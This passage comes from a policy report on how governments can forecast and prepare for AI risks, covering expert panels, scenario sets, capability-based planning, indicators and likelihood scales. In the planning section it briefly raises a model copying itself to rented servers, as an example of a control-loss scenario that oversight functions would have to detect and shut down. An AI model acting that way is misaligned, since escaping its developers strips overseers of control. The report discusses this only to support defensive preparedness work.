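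Outdated background data can also distort a good panel's forecasts. The survey put AI companies' revenue at $4.7 billion, a figure several months old, when the correct one was about $6.4 billion. Respondents who expected revenue to double or triple therefore started from too low a baseline. Their forecasts would have been well short even with the correct figure, because revenue grew almost fivefold, but a team can prevent this kind of error in an afternoon.

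### Whether experts have any skill at this range

Sceptics argue that experts cannot forecast unprecedented events years ahead, so averaging their guesses only hides their ignorance behind a number. Much of this is right. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that the field has too few resolved forecasts to check anyone's calibration. Superforecasters have a demonstrated advantage at forecasting about a year ahead, but there is little evidence for longer periods. Anderson-Samways and Delaney could cite only two studies suggesting that Delphi panels can be accurate over decades, and one on superforecasters, which covered things that change slowly, unlike frontier AI.

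A minister without a forecast still has to make her own rough estimate when she decides whether to protect the power grid, so the objection is not decisive. Anderson-Samways and Delaney argue that when trained forecasters struggle to agree, an untrained reader's intuition is even more likely to be wrong. That seems fair, but it is as much a reason to be cautious about the panel's number as to trust it.

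It is better to ask experts questions they may be able to answer. They can forecast events due within a year or two, and those forecasts will be scored. They may also be better at estimating how much something would change a risk than at estimating the risk itself. In METR's pilot, one group's estimate of extreme harm was many times the other's, but faster progress raised both estimates by similar proportions. If that pattern holds in larger studies, a panel could help judge whether a safeguard would halve a risk even when it has no idea how large the risk is.

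The spread of forecasts can also show whether the disagreement matters. Among Parry and colleagues' 77 forecasters, the middle half of estimates for a major outbreak in 2028 ran from 0.005 to 1 per cent. For an epidemic that killed 100,000 people, that is between five and 1,000 expected deaths a year. A cheap measure, such as screening DNA orders, might be justified at either end of that range. An expensive one might be justified only at the top, in which case assessors have to tell the minister that the case for it depends on which experts she believes.

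## Building scenarios and indicators when probabilities are hard to defend

Even when experts' estimates of a danger's probability differ a hundredfold, scenarios help planners work out what the government would need if the danger occurred.

### Building a set and testing a plan

The Government Office for Science explains its method in enough detail for others to copy. In 2023 its team consulted more than 70 experts and chose the five factors that would matter most to the future of AI and were hardest to predict: how capable AI becomes, who owns it and has access to it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how countries deal with one another. For each factor the team described two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030, which gave 32 combinations.

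The team then checked every outcome against every other and discarded the combinations that made no sense. An example might be a world where hardly anyone can afford the best systems but every small business relies on them. Thirteen combinations remained. Experts voted for the five they thought most varied and informative, and the team wrote the stories last.

The 2026 team used the same method with six factors, each scored from 1 to 5. Slow Burn scores 1 for capability and 4 for security, while Take-Off scores 5 for capability and 1 for security. The scores are relative, so a 1 for capability still means systems well beyond those of 2026.

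Suppose the employment ministry tests a plan to retrain 50,000 office workers as programmers by 2030. The plan fails even in Slow Burn, where AI writes nearly all code and software engineering is among the fields losing junior jobs. Training people for care work or skilled trades holds up better, because hands-on and face-to-face jobs stay fairly stable even in Take-Off. But the number of places needed differs greatly between the two scenarios. Job losses in Slow Burn are mostly limited to junior roles in a few fields, while in Take-Off only half of the people who lose their jobs to AI find new ones. The ministry could therefore decide, without a forecast, to fund a few thousand places now and get approval in advance for many more.

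The office also suggests working backwards from a future the country wants and testing plans against shocks. In one of these shocks, the safety checks agreed by government and developers fail because nobody can test a general system in all its uses.

The Department of Health and Social Care adapted the scenarios by dropping the two slow ones and testing health policy against the other three. It took high capability as given because it saw the health system's task as working out how to use advanced AI, rather than predicting whether it will exist. This saved effort, but a health service that trains fewer radiologists because it expects excellent AI should also know what would happen if the AI is good but not excellent.

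### Two sets compared

In February 2026 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, published four paths for AI in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026). The paths, which also appear in the *International AI Safety Report*, mainly describe what AI systems can do. Others can use them to work out the effects on jobs or security. The table matches them with the British scenarios.

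| OECD path | AI systems in 2030 on that path | Closest UK scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Do tasks that take people hours, unreliably and with much help | None |
| Progress slows | Useful assistants | Slow Burn, Open Frontier |
| Progress continues | Expert collaborators that can do many month-long professional tasks on a computer | Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy |
| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people at cognitive work | Take-Off |

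Each OECD path has a historical precedent. The speed of passenger aircraft climbed quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off, while DNA sequencing improved faster than exponentially from 2000 to 2020. These precedents don't show how often technologies have followed each path.

The OECD's first path has no British counterpart, and developments in 2026 have made it less plausible. It assumes that progress hit its limits soon after 2025, yet GPT-6 Astra can reportedly handle week-long software tasks. Progress could still stall next year, but by then AI systems would already be close, in software work, to those in the Slow Burn scenario, which complete tasks that take an experienced person days.

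The British scenarios are more useful to a ministry concerned with jobs or trade. AI is about equally capable in Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, but in the first, people stay involved in most work and many new jobs appear, while in the second, many office workers lose their jobs. A laboratory deciding which tests to build would probably do better with the OECD's paths, which have fewer details to argue about.

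The first British set, GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), was prepared in a hurry for the Bletchley Park summit, and the team warned that parts of it might soon be out of date. The team left out any largely benign future because the scenarios assumed no new British policy, and most of the experts consulted thought a good outcome would require some. But a set with only troubled futures cannot show what benefits a restriction would sacrifice if AI turned out well. To give a more balanced picture, the 2026 team added Augmented Growth, a scenario with an economic boom and shared safety standards.

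Other changes reflect what the team had learned since 2023:

- "AI Disappoints" became Slow Burn, because AI now seems unlikely to disappoint conclusively. Even without much better models, companies would find new uses for the ones they have.
- Job losses became a separate factor from adoption, because people can use AI widely without losing work to it.
- Transformation Economy, which replaced "AI Disrupts the Workforce", scores 5 for adoption instead of 3, because AI could not displace workers on a large scale unless many companies used it.
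- Two overlapping scenarios about advanced AI that people struggle to control merged into Take-Off.

The annex on these changes lists Slow Burn's access score as rising from 1 to 2, but the scenario itself gives 3. This small slip is a reminder that the scores are not measurements.

### Whether to attach probabilities

The Government Office for Science argues that the future of AI is deeply uncertain, meaning that even the range of possible outcomes is unknown, so more data or calculation cannot resolve it. On this view, giving a scenario a probability such as 15 per cent would present a guess as knowledge, and officials might prepare for the most likely scenario and neglect the others. The British scenarios would also be hard to assign probabilities to because they are not mutually exclusive. The future could combine several or move from one to another, so their probabilities would not have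 to add up to 100 per cent.

The opposing argument is that calling every scenario plausible does not help a planner divide a budget. A planner who weighted the four OECD scenarios equally would put 25 per cent on acceleration, while one who did the same with the five British scenarios would put 20 per cent on Take-Off. The figures differ only because the teams wrote different numbers of scenarios. Equal weights also treat unlikely futures the same as probable ones.

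Teams that decline to give probabilities still judge how likely scenarios are. The British team discarded 19 of its 32 combinations, some because they were implausible, and the health department set aside two of five scenarios. OECD (2025), a summary of an OECD expert group meeting, records a proposal to be more explicit by defining mutually exclusive scenarios and assessing the relative likelihood of each.

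Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts to structure scenarios, not as numbers to optimise around. Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without agreeing on its probability. They ask whether it is plausible, whether it would matter a great deal, and whether they are ready for it. By that standard, an AI take-off belongs among the scenarios to plan for whether experts put its probability at 5 per cent or 25. This is good advice for choosing what to plan for, but not for deciding how much to spend. The RAND team itself points out that people can justify almost any precaution by mentioning a possible catastrophe, and that money spent on speculative dangers is not available for present ones.

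Rough probability ranges are a sensible middle course, but a panel should attach them to broad capability paths rather than to whole stories, because every added detail makes a story less likely. Suppose the panel gives acceleration a 20 per cent chance, and a story about it includes five more developments, each with a 60 per cent chance given the ones before it. The chance of the whole story is 0.2 × 0.6⁵, or about 1.6 per cent. A minister who saw only that figure might dismiss a danger that the panel took seriously.

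The scenarios also have to cover every possibility. A Forecasting Research Institute survey described slow, moderate and rapid progress to 2030. A forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objects that respondents had to choose from only these three. Anyone who expected less progress than in the slow scenario could not say so. The institute had also asked what share of the panel would pick each scenario as the best fit, but it first reported the answers as probabilities of the scenarios. It later corrected the wording.

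With those problems fixed, an assessment could give progress a 0 to 10 per cent chance of stalling, 15 to 40 of slowing, 30 to 60 of continuing and 5 to 30 of accelerating. These figures are invented. The four probabilities must add up to 100 per cent, which these ranges allow because their low ends add up to 50 and their high ends to 140.

Like the spread of a panel's forecasts, such ranges are useful when every value in them supports the same decision. An emergency team that could get a dangerous AI system shut down might cost £20 million and prevent £2 billion of damage if progress accelerated. The team is worth funding if the chance of acceleration is above 1 per cent, and the whole range is above that. A £400 million programme with the same benefit needs a chance above 20 per cent, which falls within the range, so the range doesn't settle the decision. The government could pay now for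 the parts of the programme that take longest, such as legislation, and agree what evidence would justify spending the rest. If the experts' range ran from 1 to 70 per cent, the assessment should say that it has no useful estimate.

### Preparing functions instead of predicting crises

Governments usually prepare by ranking dangers by likelihood and impact. Influenza topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the plans did not anticipate a disease that people could spread without symptoms, so they fitted Covid badly. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) uses this example, among others, to argue for capability-based planning, in which a state works out which functions it would need across many possible crises and builds those. "Capability" here means something a government can do, not something an AI system can do.

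Mengesha and colleagues' main complaint about British practice is that the National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or have an assessed chance below 1 in 100,000 a year. The time limit probably matters more for AI. The biosecurity experts' estimate for a major human-caused epidemic, 0.3 per cent a year, is 300 times the minimum, but a 2026 assessment would omit a danger that first appeared in 2029. Mengesha and colleagues cite sources from 2018 and 2021 on these limits, so a team should check the current rules before repeating the criticism.

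One method starts with questions such as who would notice if an unreleased model copied itself to rented servers, which agency would take charge, and what law would let that agency order the server company to switch the machines off. A government can answer these questions without knowing how likely the event is, and the same legal power would help if criminals stole a model and ran it themselves.

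Mengesha and colleagues collected 28 scenarios about loss of control, concentration of power, biological threats and cyber attacks, and listed 65 government functions. For each pairing of scenario and function, a rater judges whether the function would be useful, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. The rater then scores the function's effectiveness and the harm it would do to others. A government can sort the results by its own rule, such as favouring functions that help in most scenarios without backfiring, or those that matter only in the worst ones.

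The pilot covered only 13 of the 65 functions, and the team did the ratings itself, with at most two ratings per item. The team judged that governments would have to prepare all but one of the 13 in advance. Biological scenarios required few of the functions, but some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 at once, so a single gap could ruin the response. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked highest under nearly every rule.

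That last result comes partly from the method, because counting the scenarios in which a function helps will usually favour broad functions. When the team counted only functions that could decisively change the outcome, mobilising institutions qualified in 4 per cent of scenarios and containing AI systems already in use qualified in 32 per cent. A government that funded only the functions that help in every scenario might be able to coordinate an emergency response but have no means of shutting down an AI system.

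Capability-based planning also has to deal with probabilities. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that without explicit weights, the choice of scenarios acts as the weighting. Terrorism accounted for 12 of the 15 scenarios that the United States once used to plan its emergency capabilities, which skewed the resulting list. Mengesha and colleagues' own collection fits Take-Off better than Slow Burn. They also don't say when a government should pay for its more expensive functions. Indicators can help with that decision.

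### Writing indicators that lead to action

An indicator is an observation chosen in advance to show which way things are going. It should come with a threshold, a date or schedule for checking it, a named person who must act, and a prepared response. "Watch for rapid progress in AI" has none of these, so no one could be held responsible for acting on it too late.

The observation also has to differ between scenarios. In the British set, AI writes nearly all code by 2030 even on the slow path, so a minister who saw that happen could not tell from it which path the country was on. The length of the software tasks AI can handle is more informative, because it reaches days on the slow path and a month or more if progress continues.

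Sarma and colleagues suggest triggers for rethinking long timelines, such as AI completing multi-week software projects or automating over half of AI research, but they warn against treating them as automatic trip wires. AI has already passed professional examinations and saturated tests meant to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically. They think thresholds are hard to set in advance and the right response depends on circumstances, so indicators should guide continuing assessment instead of committing governments to specific actions.

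They are right about drastic responses. A law that halted all training when one test result crossed a line would encourage people to cheat on the test or argue about it for months. But past milestones may equally have drawn no reaction because nobody had prepared a response or had the job of making one. A compromise is to attach modest, reversible steps to each trigger, and to require a named official to decide on anything larger within a fixed time and publish the reasons.

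Different policies also need different kinds of trigger. Sarma and colleagues would tie security measures to what AI has been shown to do, and support for workers to observed changes in jobs and wages. They add that the legislation and training capacity needed for that support take years to build, so governments have to start on them before the trigger is reached.

The first two rows of this example use the RAND triggers, with the tests and audits proposed earlier for rewriting the AGI question. The thresholds in the other two rows, and all the owners and responses, are suggestions.

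| Observation and threshold | Who checks, and when | Who must act | Prepared response | Evidence in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One AI system completes 10 of 20 secret three-week software projects | Government testing laboratory, every quarter to the end of 2028 | National security adviser, within 14 days | Drop slow progress as the main planning assumption; test the strongest in-house models | Not met, as far as anyone has tested. GPT-6 Astra reportedly manages tasks of about one working week |
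| AI does most of the work in over half of research tasks at any leading developer | Outside auditors, every six months to the end of 2028 | Chief scientific adviser, within 14 days | Monthly updates to the assessment; request research records from other developers | Anthropic's own estimate was 26 per cent in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. No outside audit |
| One model takes over a simulated company network with active defenders in 3 of 10 attempts, in two separate tests | Government testing laboratory, for each leading model to the end of 2028 | Head of the cyber security agency, within 3 days | Warn operators of power, water and banking; bring forward security repairs | Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts on a network without defenders |
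| Employment of under-25s in customer service falls 10 per cent in a year while total employment is stable | Statistics office, every quarter to the end of 2029 | Employment minister, within 30 days | Release training places that parliament has already approved | Early in the year Sarma and colleagues saw no effect in economy-wide statistics, which could hide a fall in one occupation |

The second row needs care because companies' figures for AI research are easy to confuse. OpenAI's 46 per cent, for example, is its agents' success rate on tasks of two to four hours, not the share of its research that AI does, so it is weak evidence of how close the company is to the 50 per cent trigger.

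Evidence for indicators also dates quickly. RAND's list of indicators, written early in 2026, describes leading models as well below expert level on the FrontierMath benchmark, with limited ability to carry out complex security-related operations on their own. By September, the 94 per cent score on FrontierMath and Claude Mythos Preview's simulated attack had made both descriptions out of date. Some teams use AI to keep up. The appliedAI Institute's *Preparing for the Age of AI* (2026) weighs three projections against one another and uses AI-based tools to monitor the signals, with human experts reviewing the results. It warns that the tools may miss or misread some developments.

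A threshold also has to leave enough time to respond. Suppose a government needs nine months to prepare for systems that can complete three-week projects half the time. If the length of task that AI can handle doubles every 3.6 months, as METR's latest results reportedly suggest, it will grow by a factor of 2^(9/3.6), or about 5.7, in those nine months. Three working weeks are 120 hours, so preparation should begin when the best systems reach about 21 hours. Astra has reportedly passed that point already. If the same trend continued from Astra's release in September, systems would reach three weeks around the end of February 2027. The trend may not hold, and projects of that length may prove harder than it implies, but a government that waited for the first row of the table to turn positive would be ready nine months late.

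## Stating likelihood and confidence without false precision

Teams can work for months on a forecast and then lose most of its precision by reporting it in vague words. Suppose they conclude that an event has a 15 to 25 per cent chance of happening and write that it "could well happen". One minister may take that to mean 30 per cent and another 80. Intelligence agencies and scientific panels use official scales that assign numbers to words so that readers don't have to guess.

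### Three official scales

American intelligence analysts follow the directive ICD 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015). British analysts use the Probability Yardstick, which appears in *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) from the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), whose office sets common standards for the British agencies. The UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has its own scale, which dates from 2010 and stayed the same for its sixth major assessment.

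| US intelligence (ICD 203) | UK yardstick | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain, 95–99% | Almost certain, 95% to just under 100% | Virtually certain, 99–100% |
| Very likely, 80–95% | Highly likely, 80–90% | Very likely, 90–100% |
| Likely, 55–80% | Likely or probable, 55–75% | Likely, 66–100% |
| Roughly even chance, 45–55% | Realistic possibility, 40% to just under 50% | About as likely as not, 33–66% |
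| Unlikely, 20–45% | Unlikely, 25–35% | Unlikely, 0–33% |
| Very unlikely, 5–20% | Highly unlikely, 10–20% | Very unlikely, 0–10% |
| Almost no chance, 1–5% | Remote chance, above 0% to 5% | Exceptionally unlikely, 0–1% |

The scales differ most in the middle. A danger with a 40 per cent chance is "unlikely" to an American analyst, a "realistic possibility" to a British one and "about as likely as not" to a climate scientist. Allied governments that share an AI assessment could easily misread one another's terms by applying the wrong scale.

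The British ranges have gaps between them, so an analyst who thinks the chance is 22 per cent has to choose the nearer term. This spares analysts arguments about whether something is 20 or 21 per cent likely. But the British scale has no term for exactly 50 per cent, which is sometimes the right estimate. The American scale goes no lower than 1 per cent, a serious limitation when many of the worst dangers from AI may be less likely than that.

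An AI team should normally use its own government's scale, because officials already know it. They could confuse its definitions with those of a new scale written just for AI.

The three bodies also grade confidence differently. American analysts may state a confidence level based on their sources, their reasoning and their understanding of the topic. ODNI forbids them to put the confidence level and the likelihood in the same sentence, because some readers of "We judge with low confidence that an attack is likely" will take "low" as a correction to "likely". According to a paper from the National Intelligence University, which trains American intelligence staff, the 2007 version of the directive did not define the confidence levels, so agencies used them inconsistently. The current version lists what confidence can rest on, but it still doesn't say how much evidence counts as "high".

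British analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low based on the information they have, how rigorously they analysed it, and how complex and fast-changing the subject is. They also explain where the remaining uncertainty comes from and, where appropriate, what would reduce it.

*Uncertainty* (2022), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press book, describes how the climate panel bases confidence on the amount of evidence and the agreement among experts. The panel's authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high, giving a grid of nine boxes. Robust evidence with high agreement gives the most confidence, and limited evidence with low agreement the least. For the boxes in between, authors use their judgement to choose from five levels, from very low to very high.

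The grid works well for some AI findings. The evidence that AI systems handle longer software tasks than a year ago is robust, and nearly everyone agrees. The evidence that AI is already speeding up its own development is limited and comes mostly from one company, and experts disagree about it. But the grid doesn't account for how quickly evidence goes out of date. The February 2026 finding that the best systems managed two-hour tasks half the time rested on decent evidence but was obsolete almost at once. Under the British method, the speed of change would have lowered the rating, so that method suits AI better. Teams can still use the grid's two labels to explain a rating, as long as they don't count agreement among experts who have all read the same chart.

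### What experiments have found

Writers can express a likelihood as a single figure, a range, a phrase or a combination. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015) warn in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* that the language of uncertainty can itself confuse people, and experiments on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's reports support this warning.

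In 2009 the psychologist David Budescu and two colleagues asked volunteers to read sentences from an IPCC report and say what probability each likelihood term conveyed. Some could consult the panel's key to its terms, while others saw the range printed in the sentence beside the word. Readers tended to place the terms too close to 50 per cent, and their readings varied with their opinions on climate change. Printing the range in the sentence brought readers closer to the intended meaning and to one another than providing a key did, whatever their politics. In 2014 Budescu and a larger group reported the same pattern in samples from 24 countries and 17 languages.

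The participants were members of the public, and an official who reads assessments every week probably does better. But ministers change jobs often, and most journalists never see the key. If they read assessments as the participants did, they will think rare disasters are more probable than the writers meant, and nearly certain ones less probable.

Verbal scales also lose information. In 2018, Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues measured the loss using 888,328 forecasts from a geopolitical tournament. They rounded the numerical forecasts to fit verbal scales with only a few categories, including the American directive's seven-category scale, and found that accuracy consistently fell. Most of the questions concerned events within about a year, so the result is weaker evidence about forecasts for 2035, where even good forecasters may be unable to tell 60 per cent from 70.

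The average loss of accuracy from rounding can be small. Suppose "likely" means 55 to 80 per cent, a well-calibrated analyst's forecasts are spread evenly across that range, and the reader treats them all as 67.5 per cent. The reader's average Brier score is then only about 0.005 worse than the analyst's, on a scale where always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25. The loss matters more when a decision depends on a threshold inside the range. If a precaution is worth taking only above 70 per cent, a minister who reads "likely" doesn't know whether to take it.

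PHIA defends using words rather than numbers by arguing that most intelligence judgements do not come from quantitative data, so a figure such as 55 per cent would seem more precise than it is. This is true of single figures. If a report gives the chance of an AI-enabled blackout as 23 per cent, readers will assume that somebody calculated it, and a newspaper will print it without the surrounding paragraph. The American Defense Intelligence Agency tried percentages in two of its main publications as early as 1976, but American analysts still use words tied to percentage ranges.

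The argument is much weaker against ranges. The yardstick already defines "likely" as 55 to 75 per cent, so printing that range beside the word doesn't change the analyst's meaning, and it saves readers from looking it up. A range that wide is also hard to mistake for a measurement.

Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested whether admitting uncertainty reduces the public's trust. Their five experiments, published in 2020, involved 5,780 people in all, and one experiment ran on the BBC News website. Participants read facts on subjects such as global warming and immigration, with or without a statement of uncertainty. They noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words. The experiments covered present facts, not forecasts of disasters, and a minister may react differently from a news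 reader. Still, some officials' fear that they will lose the public's trust is a poor reason to leave out a numerical range.

The best-supported format gives the range after the term every time the term is used, as in "likely (55 to 75 per cent)", and not just on the page that explains the scale.

### Evidence for, evidence against, and ignorance

A range still cannot separate uncertainty due to chance from uncertainty due to ignorance. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) proposes a way to separate them. Lohn argues that ignorance is the main source of uncertainty about AI catastrophes, and that a single probability hides it.

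In his example, a player has seen only three faces of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. Belief, in the technical sense, is the strength of the evidence for an outcome. The player knows of one star among six faces, so the belief that a star will come up is 1/6, or 17 per cent. Plausibility is 1 minus the strength of the evidence against the outcome. Two faces are known to be blank, so the plausibility of a star is 4/6, or 67 per cent. The gap between them, 3/6, represents the player's ignorance about the three unseen faces.

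If asked for a probability, the player could answer 1/3, because a third of the faces seen so far have stars. Another player could assume that each hidden face is as likely as not to have a star, and answer 5/12. The answers differ only because the players make different assumptions about the hidden faces. Belief and plausibility don't depend on such assumptions.

Lohn writes an expert's view as three numbers that add up to one: *C*, the certainty that the catastrophe will happen, *N*, the certainty that it will not, and *I*, ignorance. Then:

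- belief = *C*
- plausibility = 1 − *N*
- probability = *C* / (*C* + *N*)

For the die, *C* is 1/6, *N* is 2/6 and *I* is 3/6. Suppose an expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 25 per cent. She might mean *C* = 0.25, *N* = 0.75 and *I* = 0, if she thinks she understands the problem completely. Or she might mean *C* = 0.001, *N* = 0.003 and *I* = 0.996, if she has almost no evidence either way. The probability is the same, but the sensible responses are different. A minister who heard the second answer should probably fund research before defences, in the hope of reducing *I*.

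The method might also explain some disagreements. In one study, a worried group put the probability of an AI catastrophe 250 times higher than a sceptical group did. Lohn shows that both could have had the same belief, 0.05 per cent, if the sceptics thought they knew half of what mattered and the worried group thought they knew almost none of it. They would then disagree only about the evidence against catastrophe. Nobody asked the groups the extra questions, so this is only a mathematical possibility. Lohn thinks the reasons they gave suggest their beliefs did differ.

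Combining experts' estimates is harder. Suppose two independent experts are 15 and 20 per cent certain of a catastrophe. If the rest of each view is ignorance, Dempster's rule, the standard formula, gives a combined belief of 32 per cent and a plausibility of 100 per cent. If the rest is certainty that no catastrophe will happen, the same rule gives about 4 per cent for both. In that second case, Yager's rule, which treats the conflict between the experts as ignorance, gives a belief of 3 per cent and a plausibility of 32 per cent. The same two estimates can therefore produce a combined belief of 3 or 32 per cent, depending on whether the rest of each view is ignorance or disbelief, which most surveys don't ask.

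Lohn acknowledges that the rules can give strange results and that experts have had less practice with these quantities than with probabilities. Plausibility also has a drawback for setting priorities, because it is close to 100 per cent for almost any danger that nobody has studied. Ranking dangers by plausibility would put the least understood at the top, even if there were no reason to expect them.

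Lohn suggests that policymakers keep asking for probabilities but also ask how strong the evidence is that an event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. The team can put the answers in the confidence statement in words, without the formulas. "Little evidence either way" and "strong evidence on both sides" would both earn a low rating, and a minister would want to know which one applied.

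### The cyber centre's forecasts after eighteen months

A real assessment shows how far a good scale helps and where it stops helping. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is the part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, that protects the country's networks. NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* came out in May 2025. It has the yardstick near the top, and its writers used the terms throughout. Each of these judgements can be turned back into numbers:

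| Judgement in May 2025 | Term | Range |
|---|---|---|
| AI will make parts of cyber intrusion more effective and efficient | Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |
| AI will increase the volume and impact of intrusions by improving existing techniques, not by creating new kinds of threat | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Critical systems will become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027, if defences lag or stay the same | Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
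| Someone will develop fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks by 2027 | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Everyone will have access to AI for cyber defence by 2027 | Remote chance | Above 0% to 5% |

The judgement about existing techniques has held up so far. The centre's latest annual review found that none of the AI use it observed in real attacks had enabled a new class of attack, according to *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them* (2026) by the industry body techUK. In April the centre's head, Richard Horne, had similarly described new models as "not finding new attacks" (Manthorpe, 2026, *UK's top cybersecurity chief warns against AI threats*). The centre is assessing its own judgement here, and it can count only the attacks it knows about.

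The 2025 assessment's judgement about fully automated attacks, that skilled people would remain involved in every advanced attack, looks weaker. By spring 2026 an AI system had taken over a simulated company network in six of ten attempts, though nobody was defending it. By December NCSC itself had published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which is very different in tone from the 2025 assessment.

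But nobody can be sure whether the forecast has failed. The centre did not define an "advanced" attack, and "development" could mean that a laboratory builds such a system or that criminals use one. "To 2027" could mean to the start of that year or to its end. Even if the event had clearly happened, that would not have proved the forecasters wrong, because events with a 25 to 35 per cent chance should happen about three times in ten.

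Another problem is that the near-certain judgements are too broad. Five of the six key judgements in the summary contain the words "almost certainly", yet the introduction warns that "technical surprise is likely", which on the yardstick means a 55 to 75 per cent chance. Both can be true only because the judgements are so broad. The judgement that AI will continue to make parts of hacking more efficient would be true in almost any future, so it gives a minister very little to act on. ODNI tells American analysts not to avoid difficult judgements just to reduce the risk of being wrong, and the centre would have benefited from the same advice.

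The published text also has no confidence ratings, though the centre's analysts belong to the PHIA community, whose method calls for them. A fuller version may have included them. Without them, readers of the public version could not tell that the forecast about automated attacks depended on a fast-moving subject, while the forecast about unequal access to defences depended on familiar facts about money and old equipment.

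The earlier edition, NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* (January 2024), was better in one respect. It stated that it assumed no significant breakthrough in transformative AI during the next two years, and that a breakthrough could change its findings on malware and newly discovered software flaws, so readers knew what to watch for. The 2025 edition has no equivalent sentence, although the assumption was more doubtful by then.

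A replacement, NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), covers the period to 2028. *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports one of the centre's new forecasts, that by 2028 attackers will likely use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale. This forecast is about what attackers will do, so it will be easier to score than a claim about efficiency, provided somebody defines "at scale" first.

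### Rewriting a vague finding in four stages

In its common standards for analysts, PHIA (2025) requires judgements that evidence could prove wrong, each with a hypothesis, a verbal probability and a timeframe. A team can reach that standard in stages. Here is a typical first draft:

> AI could soon pose a serious threat to the electricity grid.

No evidence could ever contradict this sentence. The first stage is to name an event that an investigator could recognise:

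> Attackers could use an AI system to carry out part of a break-in that cuts off power to at least 100,000 people in this country.

The writers now have to decide who will say whether AI was involved, since almost every attacker may soon use it for something, if only to translate emails. They could rely on the cyber security agency's published report of the incident. The second stage adds a date:

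> Before 1 January 2029, attackers could cut off power to at least 100,000 people in this country by using an AI system to carry out part of a break-in.

"Could" still allows anything from one chance in a million to near certainty. The third stage replaces it with a range. Take the five invented forecasts used earlier, of 2, 5, 10, 30 and 60 per cent:

> We put the chance that attackers will do this before 1 January 2029 at 5 to 30 per cent. Our five experts' estimates ranged from 2 to 60 per cent.

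The range contains the middle three forecasts. It stretches across several terms on the British yardstick, from "remote chance" to "unlikely", so the writers should print the numbers and leave the word out. Choosing "highly unlikely" because it sits in the middle would hide most of the disagreement. The last stage adds confidence, in separate sentences, with its reasons and what would change it:

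> We have low confidence in this range. Nobody has carried out such an attack, so we rely on the judgement of five people. In tests, AI has taken over simulated networks, but those networks had no defenders. We would raise the range if an AI system took over a defended copy of a grid control network in two independent tests. We would lower it if the strongest systems kept failing such tests with the best available tools.

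This is much longer than the first draft, and a team cannot write this much about every finding. It should do so for the few that a minister might act on. Minor findings need only a term, a range and a date.

The first draft would have let the minister keep whatever view she already held. With the revised draft, she may still be unable to decide, because the range straddles the 15 per cent threshold for protecting the grid, but she knows why and which test might settle the question.

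### Rounding

Writers should use only as many digits as the evidence supports. For a probability based on judgement, rounding to the nearest 5 or 10 percentage points is usually enough in the middle of the scale. The combined forecast of 13 per cent from the earlier example would become "about 10 to 15 per cent", and the 4.7-month doubling time for AI's cyber abilities would become "roughly five months, and recently revised".

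When reporting test results, the team should include the raw count, such as "6 of 10 attempts", because "60 per cent" could equally describe 600 attempts out of 1,000. The count also lets readers check the uncertainty interval.

A team should also round only after it has finished its calculations. If it rounds a yearly risk of 1.5 per cent up to 2 and then works out the risk over ten years, it gets 18 per cent instead of 14. Since Friedman's results suggest that rounded forecasts are less accurate, the team should keep each expert's original figure in an annex, where it can later be scored. These figures won't contradict the rounded ones in the report as long as the annex explains that they are individual opinions.

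### Very small probabilities

Likelihood terms are least useful for very small probabilities. The biosecurity experts mentioned earlier estimated the yearly risk of a major human-caused epidemic at 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI reached a certain level of skill. Both figures are a "remote chance" on the British yardstick, so a report that used only the term would show no change even if the risk rose fivefold. The American scale has no term for 0.3 per cent.

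Below about 5 per cent, a team should use numbers, preferably in the form "1 in 300 a year", which is easier to picture than 0.3 per cent. It should always state the period, because a risk of 0.3 per cent a year adds up to about 3 per cent over ten years, and one of 1.5 per cent a year to about 14 per cent. A reader who compares the first risk over a decade with the second over a year will wrongly conclude that the first is larger.

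The width of a range for a rare event should be a multiple instead of a number of percentage points. "1 per cent, give or take 1 point" includes zero, even though nobody meant that the event was impossible. "Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 50" shows a twentyfold disagreement. The team can also give an upper limit without a lower one if it has evidence only for the upper one.

Whether a government considers a danger at all can depend on a very small probability. Britain's national risk assessment generally requires a likelihood of at least 1 in 100,000 or other credible evidence, according to a description published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024). No one can estimate the risk of an unprecedented AI disaster well enough to tell 1 in 50,000 from 1 in 200,000. If experts' estimates fall on both sides of such a minimum, the team should report that and keep the danger on the list, because the estimates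 are too uncertain to justify dropping it.

### "Cannot rule out"

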